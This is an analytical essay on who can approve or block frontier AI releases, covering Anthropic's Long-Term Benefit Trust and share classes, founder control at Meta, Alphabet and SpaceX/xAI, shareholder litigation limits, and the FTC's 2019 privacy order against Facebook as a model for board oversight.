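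The trust had four members when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

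Cuéllar's move weakens the claim that trustees are disinterested. Nothing suggests he did the company any favours as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who would offer it. A waiting period of two or three years before a former trustee could join the staff would remove most of that incentive.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise. The four trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work in that area. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The lack of safety expertise matters less than it would on OpenAI's SSC, because trustees choose directors and do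 not review models. But they would still need technical advice from outside the company to judge whether a director had been right to approve a release.

The trust has also been slow to use the seats it controls. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director. By 7 October the trust had three directors in office: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

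Because the trustees had left a seat empty, the board had six directors for more than four months, and the trust's three could not outvote the other three. Anthropic's charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a release. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion ordinarily fails, so he would have kept his job.

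### Whether the trust has a say over a release

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to tell the trust before certain releases, and Kahn writes that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

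The charter that loops examined was more modest. It required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That might cover selling the model's weights, but probably not offering the model to customers from Anthropic's own servers, which is how the company normally releases one. In loops's reading, the notice is meant to let the trust act through the directors it has elected.

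Those directors could stop a release if all four seats were filled and they agreed. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which KSL says Anthropic has set up. The board could give this committee full power over releases, but it is not known to have done so. A trustee who objects to a launch must therefore persuade directors who may not share the objection. If they refuse, the trust can replace them, but it took months to fill one vacancy, and a launch can be days away.

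### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's founders meant the trust to be changeable in some circumstances. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust described three ways to amend it. One allows a large enough majority of the stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company has often called the trust an experiment, and there is a reasonable case for letting stockholders change it if it goes wrong. The trustees choose their own successors, so without this power nobody could remove trustees who became incompetent or eccentric.

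AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this exception could defeat the trust's purpose. If stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, it can protect the mission only when enough of them do not object. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be or how quickly it could act. In October 2026, loops checked the charter and found that it contained no override. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the unpublished agreement.

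The stock market listing has changed who could appoint and remove Anthropic's directors. The company now has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class N shares carry almost no votes at Anthropic but carry control at OpenAI.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on directors | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
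| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the vote for three seats | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote for the same three seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the holders of four seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None in ordinary elections; votes on a few other matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

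Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust is probably among the "limited matters" on which holders of Class E shares can vote. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) had reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could overrule the trust.

The change is a real gain because it makes it harder for Amazon, Google or a group of hedge funds to get rid of an inconvenient trust. But the chief executive's co-founders and staff would now decide whether to keep it. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff, with Microsoft's help, overturned a decision they had no legal power to overturn. A similar revolt at Anthropic might need no outside help or threat to resign, because employees could vote alongside the founders.

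The rules for counting Class E votes would matter a good deal. Requiring, say, two-thirds of all employees to vote against the trust, after a delay of several months, would guard against a hasty decision in a crisis, whereas a simple majority with no delay would let a popular chief executive defeat the trust within days.

Once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the founders' share, the share lapses after 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect at a time. That would better protect a future board from investors who wanted a model released sooner.

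### Money, listings and pressure from outside

Selling shares to the public has made Anthropic less dependent on any single backer. According to Zinner, the sale raised about $117 billion after costs, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months from October 2026. With that much cash, Anthropic could hold a model back for some time without running out of money. But directors deciding whether to delay a model will also know that the company's longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and that it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

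Seven companies bought shares privately at the time of the listing, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised money and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Google's contract, for example, still offers another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft had influence at OpenAI in 2023 without a vote, because of what it could offer other people.

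OpenAI has moved more slowly towards a listing. It filed confidential papers in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, partly because some of its plans would be easier as a private company (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The California agreement does not prevent a listing. OpenAI could sell shares that carry no vote on directors to the public without needing the Foundation's approval under clause 7, and the Foundation would still appoint the whole board.

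Investors might pay less for such shares, or refuse to buy them. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable price. This is plausible, since OpenAI tried to loosen the nonprofit's control in 2024. But California would have to consent to ending its agreement. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that the market will not accept a mission-controlled company, because Anthropic has just sold around $100 billion of shares to investors who cannot elect most of its board.

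Public trading could add a different sort of pressure. Employees and directors would see within hours how investors reacted to a delayed model, and employees who own shares would see what the delay cost them. But employees who have been able to sell some of their shares can better afford to resign over a release they consider reckless.

### Powers that nobody has used

These structures may hold only until they obstruct investors and staff, as in November 2023. Alternatively, they may influence decisions even when nobody uses them, because a chief executive will avoid proposing things that directors with the power to dismiss him would reject.

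The second view is hard to test because outsiders cannot distinguish a company in which the threat works perfectly from one in which nobody takes it seriously. Anthropic's trust is not known to have removed a director or opposed a release. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, two months after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. There is no evidence that the trustees or their directors were involved, and Dario Amodei may simply have thought it was the right decision.

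There is better evidence that legal control can survive pressure if someone outside the company has a reason to defend it. In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors because two attorneys general insisted. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent defender, so its trustees would have to go to court themselves, against a company that most of the founders and staff might support.

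The threat of dismissal has also become less believable at OpenAI since 2023, because Altman and every director who has joined since know that nearly all his employees took his side when the board fired him that year. A board that relies on dismissal will find the most popular leaders the hardest to restrain, even though employees may like a leader for reasons that have little to do with safety.

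Directors can delay a model much more easily than they can dismiss a chief executive. By Kolter's account, the SSC's two formal requests for delay met no pushback. Nobody threatened to resign. Most employees can accept a three-week delay, especially if the directors explain what they are waiting for. A board that can stop a single release is therefore less likely to provoke a revolt than one whose only serious power is to dismiss the chief executive, although it may still need that power if the chief executive ignores the order.

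## Companies where a founder holds most of the votes

At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, the chief executive has enough votes to replace the directors. He could do so without a revolt like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft forced out most of the directors even though the board still had legal authority. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the two founders together hold a majority of the votes, but neither is chief executive.

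### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, each carrying k votes, and every other share carries one. The founder casts ks votes for every 1 − s votes that everyone else casts, so the founder's share of the vote is:

v = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

Founders' shares usually carry ten votes each, while other shares carry one. A founder who owns 13 per cent of the company's shares therefore has about 60 per cent of the votes. If each founder share carries k votes, the founder has a majority when they own more than 1/(k + 1) of all shares, which is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, at ten votes a share. A founder who sold down from 40 per cent of the shares to 10 per cent would reduce their exposure to the company's losses by three-quarters and still have 53 per cent of the votes.

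Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this simple case. He has about 61 per cent of the votes and 13.5 per cent of the shares, judging by the turnout Meta (2026) reported for its May annual meeting and the count of his votes in *Meta AGM Results*, a post by a corporate governance blogger.

Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes and make up 45 per cent of all shares. If a fraction c of all shares has no vote, the denominator of the formula becomes ks + 1 − s − c, and a founder needs only (1 − c)/(k + 1) of the shares for a majority. At Alphabet that is 5 per cent. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Larry Page has 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, so each year's awards shrink the founders' stake without affecting their control.

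| Company | Founder | Share of all shares | Share of votes | Founder's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% | Chief executive and chairman |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 6% together | 52.7% together | Directors |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | About 42.5% | 82.4%, or 84.4% with share options | Chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman |

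SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. The figures for Musk's voting power come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June. The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent is the proportion of votes he held just before the share sale.

Founders also control AI companies outside the United States. *Public Company, Private Control* (Epstein, 2026) cites a report that investors in the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to put their money into a partnership managed by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so that he would keep absolute control. The only exception was a state investment fund, which received votes in the company itself.

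### Why SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk

SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Their holders alone elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, and can remove those directors without giving a reason. On a board of eight, they would choose five. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, but Musk has a majority in that vote too.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk from the board, the chairmanship or his job as chief executive, and he holds 93.6 per cent of that class, counting his options. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which investors pointed out that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the rule "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

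Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, says that executives serve at the discretion of the board. Meta's directors could therefore dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, although he could then elect a board that would reappoint him. SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk as chief executive, even by a unanimous vote.

Musk could also keep control with a much smaller stake. Other people hold fewer than 500 million of SpaceX's Class B shares, out of about 13 billion shares of all kinds. If they kept theirs, he could sell until he held only slightly more Class B shares than they do, less than 4 per cent of the company, and still elect most of the board and block his own removal. He would then bear less than 4 per cent of any fall in SpaceX's value after a disastrous release. Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, whose criticism of the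 listing Epstein summarises, warn about controllers with small minority stakes.

A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it, but not when it passes to family members or certain trusts. Musk's heirs could therefore inherit control over xAI's models whether or not they knew anything about AI.

Musk's voting power may change if SpaceX combines with Tesla, his car company. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported on 4 December that the two companies had not agreed terms. If Tesla's other shareholders were paid in one-vote SpaceX shares, Musk's overall share of the vote would fall, but Class B holders would still have the right to choose most of the directors.

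SpaceX, like Anthropic, is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, in SpaceX's case because Musk has more than half the votes for directors. It therefore doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees to handle pay and nominations, and it said it would use some of these exemptions. Meta would also qualify because of Zuckerberg's votes, but all its other directors count as independent, and only independent directors sit on its standing committees. This difference affects who hears the safety staff's case, though a director can meet Nasdaq's test of independence and still owe the seat to the founder's votes.

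### Lawsuits and shareholder proposals in Texas and Delaware

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue, usually on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require that the shareholders bringing such a suit together own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3 per cent of the shares. SpaceX chose the full 3 per cent, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Besides Musk, only Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, holds that much among the people in the prospectus's table of major holders and insiders, and he does so through his investment funds. By comparison, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware may need only $2 million of shares to sue over how the directors balanced their duties.

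A shareholder with enough shares to sue would still have to overcome Texas's version of the business judgment rule, and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A director who approved a dangerous model after reading the test results carelessly would probably not be held liable.

Under the June text, shareholder claims against SpaceX go first to the Texas Business Court. Arbitration applies only if another court has finally refused to send a case there, although news reports often said that it covers all claims. If arbitration proves unenforceable too, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also bars shareholders from jury trials and class actions in all of these venues. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement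 the SEC's new* (2026) described the whole arrangement as among the most comprehensive that any major company had adopted on going public. Courts have not yet tested much of it, although a federal judge upheld a similar 3 per cent threshold at another Texas company.

The same threshold applies to proposals for a shareholder vote. Anyone who wants SpaceX's shareholders to vote on the oversight of Grok, xAI's model, must have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and must canvass the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes, which must include Musk because he has more than 80 per cent.

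The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that buyers of the ordinary shares would have little or no voice even as their stake in the company grew. Its letter was dated 9 June, three days before trading began. Mark Uyeda, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, advised investors who disliked the terms not to buy. That is reasonable advice for investors, although some index funds may have to buy. It does not help people who own no shares but could be harmed by a model.

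Delaware, where Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, has also made its corporate law more favorable to controlling shareholders. Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, narrowed the internal records that shareholders can inspect, which makes it harder to find out what a founder knew about a model. It also freed controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness. Another provision made it easier for companies to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from legal challenge, but it matters little here because releasing a model is not normally a deal with the founder.

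### What happens when a committee says no

No Meta committee is known to have the right to refuse approval for a frontier model that Zuckerberg wants to release. The audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", including for generative AI, but its published duties do not mention approving models.

Zuckerberg would probably first try to persuade the committee. He presides over board meetings and can call a special one. He might bring new test results or offer a narrower release, and the committee might be right to accept. But its members would know that he decides whether they keep their seats. In May 2026 John Elkann, who sits on the committee that nominates directors, won re-election with 82.7 per cent of the vote. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that Elkann would have had 44.6 per cent without Zuckerberg's votes.

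If persuasion failed, Zuckerberg could ask the full board to change the committee's charter or membership, which would require the votes of seven of the twelve directors. Boards routinely reorganise their committees. In June 2025 Meta's board replaced two, one for audit and risk and the other for privacy and product compliance, with two new ones. Nothing suggests that a dispute prompted this, but a board could use the same procedure to take a release decision away from directors who disagreed with him. The audit and privacy committee has some protection because, under a 2019 federal privacy order, only the nominating committee can recommend adding or removing its members.

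If the board backed its committee, Zuckerberg could still use his votes as a shareholder to remove the directors. Unless Meta's charter forbids it, he could do this without a meeting by signing a written consent, and his signature alone could be enough. The new directors could then rewrite the committee's charter and approve the release, all within days. At SpaceX, Musk can remove the Class B directors with his own votes and fill their seats himself.

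Something similar happened at the retailer Sears Hometown, where a committee of directors wanted to liquidate part of the company. Edward Lampert, the controlling shareholder, thought this would destroy value, so he removed two of the directors and changed the bylaws to make liquidation much harder. In 2024 a Delaware court held that a controlling shareholder who uses votes in this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but it found that Lampert had acted in good faith and upheld the intervention. A founder who sincerely believed that a model was safe could also argue good faith. Under the 2025 law, even a grossly negligent founder would face less risk of having to pay damages.

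A refusal could still influence the founder. A listed company must report the removal of a director within four business days, and the removal of three directors over a safety test would be hard to keep out of the news. Employees and regulators could ask about it before the model reached the public, or soon afterwards. The founder might prefer to delay the release by a month. The committee cannot stop a determined founder, but it can make a release slow and embarrassing, which may be enough to dissuade one who is in doubt.

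The outcome at Alphabet would be less certain. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds too few votes to remove any director without the founders' help. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, and if they disagreed, the holders of the other 47.3 per cent of the votes would decide. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) also lists John Hennessy as independent chair. A committee could therefore refuse Pichai with some confidence as long as at least one founder stayed neutral. But Brin has returned to work on Gemini, the company's main AI model, and may not be neutral about its release.

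No Alphabet committee is known to hold such a power either. In October 2025 the company set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to help the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and the committee met once that year.

### Zuckerberg's and Musk's part in past decisions

Neither Meta's 2025 safety framework nor xAI's names the person who decides on a release, so outsiders have to rely on court papers, anonymous sources and the founders' statements.

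Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible kind of release, and Zuckerberg has set out Meta's policy on it under his own name. In July 2024, when Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, he wrote an open letter arguing that open models would probably be safer than closed ones. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. Neither statement shows who reviewed a particular model or whether anyone could have overruled him.

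In documents released in January 2026 from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for AI chatbots when safety staff were worried about romantic and sexual conversations with minors. Meta said the state had selected documents to give a misleading impression. The documents contain employees' accounts and not Zuckerberg's own messages, so they are better evidence of what his staff believed he had decided than of what he decided. Their belief also matters because employees who think the founder has ruled on a safeguard are unlikely to raise it again.

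At xAI, Musk has announced releases himself. In August 2025 he posted on X, which xAI then owned, that the weights of Grok 2.5 were public and that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. A public promise from the controlling shareholder makes it awkward for anyone inside the company to ask for more time.

In January 2026 users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. CNN quoted a single anonymous source with knowledge of xAI, who said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". Musk said he was not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors, and warned that people who used it to create illegal material would face consequences. X then restricted the editing of pictures of real people, after the harm had already occurred.

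These cases mostly concern chatbots and images, not weapons or cyberattacks, but they are the best public evidence of how the two founders treat a safeguard that makes a product less attractive. None of them shows a director intervening.

### Shareholder votes on AI oversight

Shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta voted on AI proposals in 2026. Neither company publishes results by class of share, so analysts estimate how outsiders voted by assuming that insiders supported the board. A proposal for Alphabet to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter received 461 million of about 12.4 billion votes cast, or 3.7 per cent. Excluding the 8.4 billion Class B votes, those 461 million votes were 11.5 per cent of the remaining total of about 4 billion.

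| Proposal | Support as cast | Estimated support without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: assessment of AI chatbots' effect on data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
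| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: change to the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The Alphabet estimates leave out all Class B votes, including the few that belong to neither founder, while the Meta estimates leave out only Zuckerberg's.

The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want equal voting rights for all shares, but most did not support these proposals for more board oversight of AI. Some may have accepted the boards' replies. Alphabet pointed to its new Risk and Compliance Committee, and Meta said its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the use of data in AI. Others may have thought another report would achieve little. None of the proposals was for directors to approve frontier models before release, so the results do not show how shareholders would vote on that.

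Equal votes alone would probably not make these companies more cautious. If Zuckerberg lost his extra votes, he would still be Meta's largest shareholder, but outside investors would hold most of the votes. Those investors have shown only modest interest in overseeing AI and, like most investors, they care about revenue. However, a safety committee that refused a release would then have to persuade many shareholders instead of one man, and its members could expect not to be removed within days.

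### Research on dual-class companies

Economists have studied dual-class companies for decades, mainly to learn whether unequal votes cost outside investors money. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey published in September by the European Corporate Governance Institute, found the evidence inconclusive, as did Adams and Ferreira's 2008 survey.

For their new survey, Adams and Ferreira assembled data on American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. Their main sample has 3,290 companies, with 20,123 yearly observations of their boards after listing. The proportion that listed with unequal votes rose from about 10 per cent in 2000 to about 35 per cent in 2025. The recent companies with unequal votes are mostly technology companies backed by venture capital and led by their founders. Their boards otherwise look much like those of other companies,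 and Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that their chief executives stay in office longer.

This last finding counts against the view that unequal votes exist to keep founders in their jobs, but it may have little bearing on Musk or Zuckerberg. It is an average over thousands of companies, including many whose founders had weaker control or wanted to leave. The comparison is also descriptive, as Adams and Ferreira make clear, so it cannot show how long the same people would have lasted with ordinary shares.

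In some theories, separating votes from profits makes a change of control easier. In a company with one class of shares, a better manager who wants control must buy a large block from the incumbent, who knows more about its value and may hold out for too high a price. If the votes are concentrated in fewer shares, the buyer needs fewer of them and a deal is more likely. But this depends on the buyer receiving the votes. Class B shares at Alphabet and SpaceX normally lose their extra votes when sold, so a buyer could buy Musk's whole SpaceX stake and get no more than one vote per share.

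Studies of these companies' financial performance have mixed results. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) cites one in which American companies with two or more classes of shares outperformed the rest, on average, over five and ten years. It also cites an ECGI paper in which such companies were at first worth more than comparable ones but traded at a discount about seven to nine years after listing. Both findings can be true, because the first is about returns and the second compares valuations at different ages. Technology shares also did very well over this period, so it is hard to credit the voting structure for the higher returns. If the decline with age is real, it is a reason for concern about Meta, which listed in 2012, and Google, which listed in 2004.

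Bebchuk and Kastiel have focused on how a controller whose stake shrinks bears less of the cost of a bad decision but keeps any private benefit, such as fame or a favour to another of the controller's companies. Adams and Ferreira note that Bebchuk and Kastiel also warn that these risks will grow as the law constrains controllers less. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that investors should worry about this even if they think nobody could run SpaceX better.

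Little of this research measures safety. A company can reward its shareholders for ten years while taking a small annual risk of an accident that harms millions of other people, and it would look like a success in studies of share prices. The argument about shrinking stakes applies best to safety. A founder who gains prestige from releasing the leading model, and bears a small part of the losses if it goes wrong, has a reason to release it too early. But most of those losses would fall on people who own no shares, so a founder with a large stake would not weigh them properly either.

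### The defence of founder control

In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that founders with secure control can make long-term investments that other chief executives would have to abandon. Alphabet is their best example. They write that analysts pressed it for years to raise profits by cutting spending on DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and Waymo, its self-driving car business. The founders could ignore them, and both investments now look wise. Epstein makes a similar case for SpaceX, which went through years of failures before its reusable rockets worked.

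Sonnenfeld and Tian describe both very good and very bad results at companies with unequal votes, and they do not claim that the structure suits every company. The disasters include cases where an ageing founder would not leave or unprepared heirs took over. They also point out that Enron and Lehman Brothers collapsed without supervoting founders. They report that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies had controllers who stayed for over twenty years, but this is weak evidence of what happens when a typical founder stays that long, because the ten were chosen for their performance.

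The argument about short-term pressure applies to safety as well as research. A founder with most of the votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg, could hold back a profitable model for six months without fearing a shareholder revolt, whereas an ordinary chief executive might lose the job. Critics of dual-class shares seldom mention this advantage. But the same votes also protect a founder who releases a model over the objections of every director, so the benefit depends on what the founder wants.

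Musk has presented his own control as a safeguard. Adams and Ferreira quote what he told Tesla's investors in 2025, when he was asking for more votes there: "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". The worry about who would take over such an army is sensible, but a technology too dangerous to leave to whichever shareholders win the next vote is also too dangerous to leave to one man whom nobody can remove, and later to his heirs.

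## Legal limits placed on a controlling founder

A founder who holds most of the votes can agree to limits on their own power, or a government can require them. The closest precedent is the privacy order the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained against Facebook, now Meta, in 2019. The order covered personal data, not AI, but it required directors who owed their seats to Mark Zuckerberg to supervise decisions he had been free to make alone.

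In March 2018, news reports revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used personal data from millions of Facebook users, gathered through a personality quiz, to profile American voters. Facebook was already under an FTC privacy order from 2012. In July 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, which a federal judge approved in April 2020.

### The privacy committee and the outside assessor

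The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) required Facebook to set up a privacy committee of directors who were neither executives nor employees. The committee must meet at least four times a year, and management must brief it every quarter on the company's privacy programme and any new risks. Facebook's board may add or remove committee members only if a nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, recommends the change. The board also needs the nominating committee's recommendation to nominate anyone as a director.

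An outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years and reports to the FTC. Facebook selects the assessor, but the FTC and the privacy committee must approve the choice, and a dismissal requires the agreement of a majority of the committee. The committee and the assessor meet every quarter, partly without management. Chopra (2019), a commissioner who voted against the settlement, pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook under the 2012 order while the company was breaking it. The new order forbids the assessor to rely mainly on what management asserts.

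Facebook also needs the committee's approval to appoint the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and removing one requires a majority vote of the committee's members.

Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company knows of no material breach it has not corrected or disclosed. Every year, they must also certify compliance with the whole order. A false certification can bring personal civil and criminal penalties, according to Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy*. Zuckerberg may rely on statements from his staff, so an honest mistake by one of them would probably not put him at risk, but he cannot disclaim responsibility for privacy. A similar signed certification before each release of a frontier model would at least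 show who made the decision.

The order also requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of a new or modified product before introducing it, and to record whether the reviewers approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, the company must also list the safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, with its reasons. This process resembles an AI company's safety framework, except that a regulator can enforce it. But Facebook's own staff carry out the review. The privacy committee has a right to be informed and to approve a few appointments, but it does not vote on the result of the review or have any other power over a launch.

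### Whether Zuckerberg could remove a member

The order made Facebook add a charter clause that protects the committee's members. Shareholders can remove a member from the board for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding shares. Facebook may not change the clause while the order is in force, which is until at least April 2040.

Zuckerberg had nearly 60 per cent of the votes in 2019, so he could not have removed a member in this way by himself. He would have needed about one in six of the other shareholders' votes. With his present 61 per cent, he would need about one in seven.

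However, Zuckerberg has easier ways to remove a member. The two-thirds rule applies only when the member's privacy work is the sole reason for removal, or when shareholders use another reason as a pretext to avoid the rule. Removal for any other genuine reason takes only a majority of the votes, which Zuckerberg holds. A member who suspected a pretext would have to prove it in court.

The clause also covers only removal, so it does not stop Zuckerberg from electing somebody else at the next annual meeting. The order prevents the board from nominating a candidate without the nominating committee's support, but its wording does not prevent a shareholder from doing so. The clause does not protect members of the nominating committee either, and Chopra noted that Zuckerberg could essentially choose them or vote not to keep them. A new nominating committee could then recommend that the board move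 an uncooperative director off the privacy committee.

The founder's votes alone therefore could not openly remove a member for doing the job, but they could probably have much the same effect within a year. The FTC might well treat this as an attempt to evade its order, and that threat probably protects members better than the voting threshold does.

The protection would be weaker still in a dispute over AI. It covers a member's duties under the order, which all concern privacy. It probably would not cover a member who opposed releasing a model because it could help with cyberattacks, and Zuckerberg could then remove that member with a simple majority.

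### The dissents and the 2023 allegations

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, with the Republicans in favour and the Democrats against. The agency said the committee would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Chopra called the committee largely powerless, because it could not veto any management decision and its members owed their duties to shareholders, not users. Facebook could still combine data from Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, provided it wrote down the risks. Chopra compared this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring seatbelts.

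Chopra also objected that the settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from liability, although the majority had not cited any deposition of Zuckerberg. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*.

Chopra was right that the committee could not stop a product, but he gave too little weight to its control over the assessor and the compliance officers. A committee with those powers can find out what is happening, even if it can do little about it.

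In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed a tougher one. The agency relied on a law that lets it change its orders when the facts have changed or the public interest requires it. The new order would have stopped Meta from using minors' data to target advertising. It would also have barred new products until an assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. That condition would have given an outsider something close to an approval right over every new Meta product. Meta called the allegations "without merit" and told The Record that it had spent more than $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019.

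Nobody has yet decided who is right, because the two sides have been arguing about which body may change the order. Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the settlement, ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025 and sent the case back. The government argued in April 2026 that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). In November, Meta's lawyer was still telling Kelly that only his court had authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The proposed restrictions are not in force, more than three and a half years after the accusation.

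### The shareholders' lawsuit

In April 2018, Meta shareholders began a derivative suit accusing the directors of failing to stop the privacy violations. They later alleged that the directors had agreed to the $5 billion FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. If that is true, Zuckerberg's influence over the board shaped the FTC order that was meant to limit that influence.

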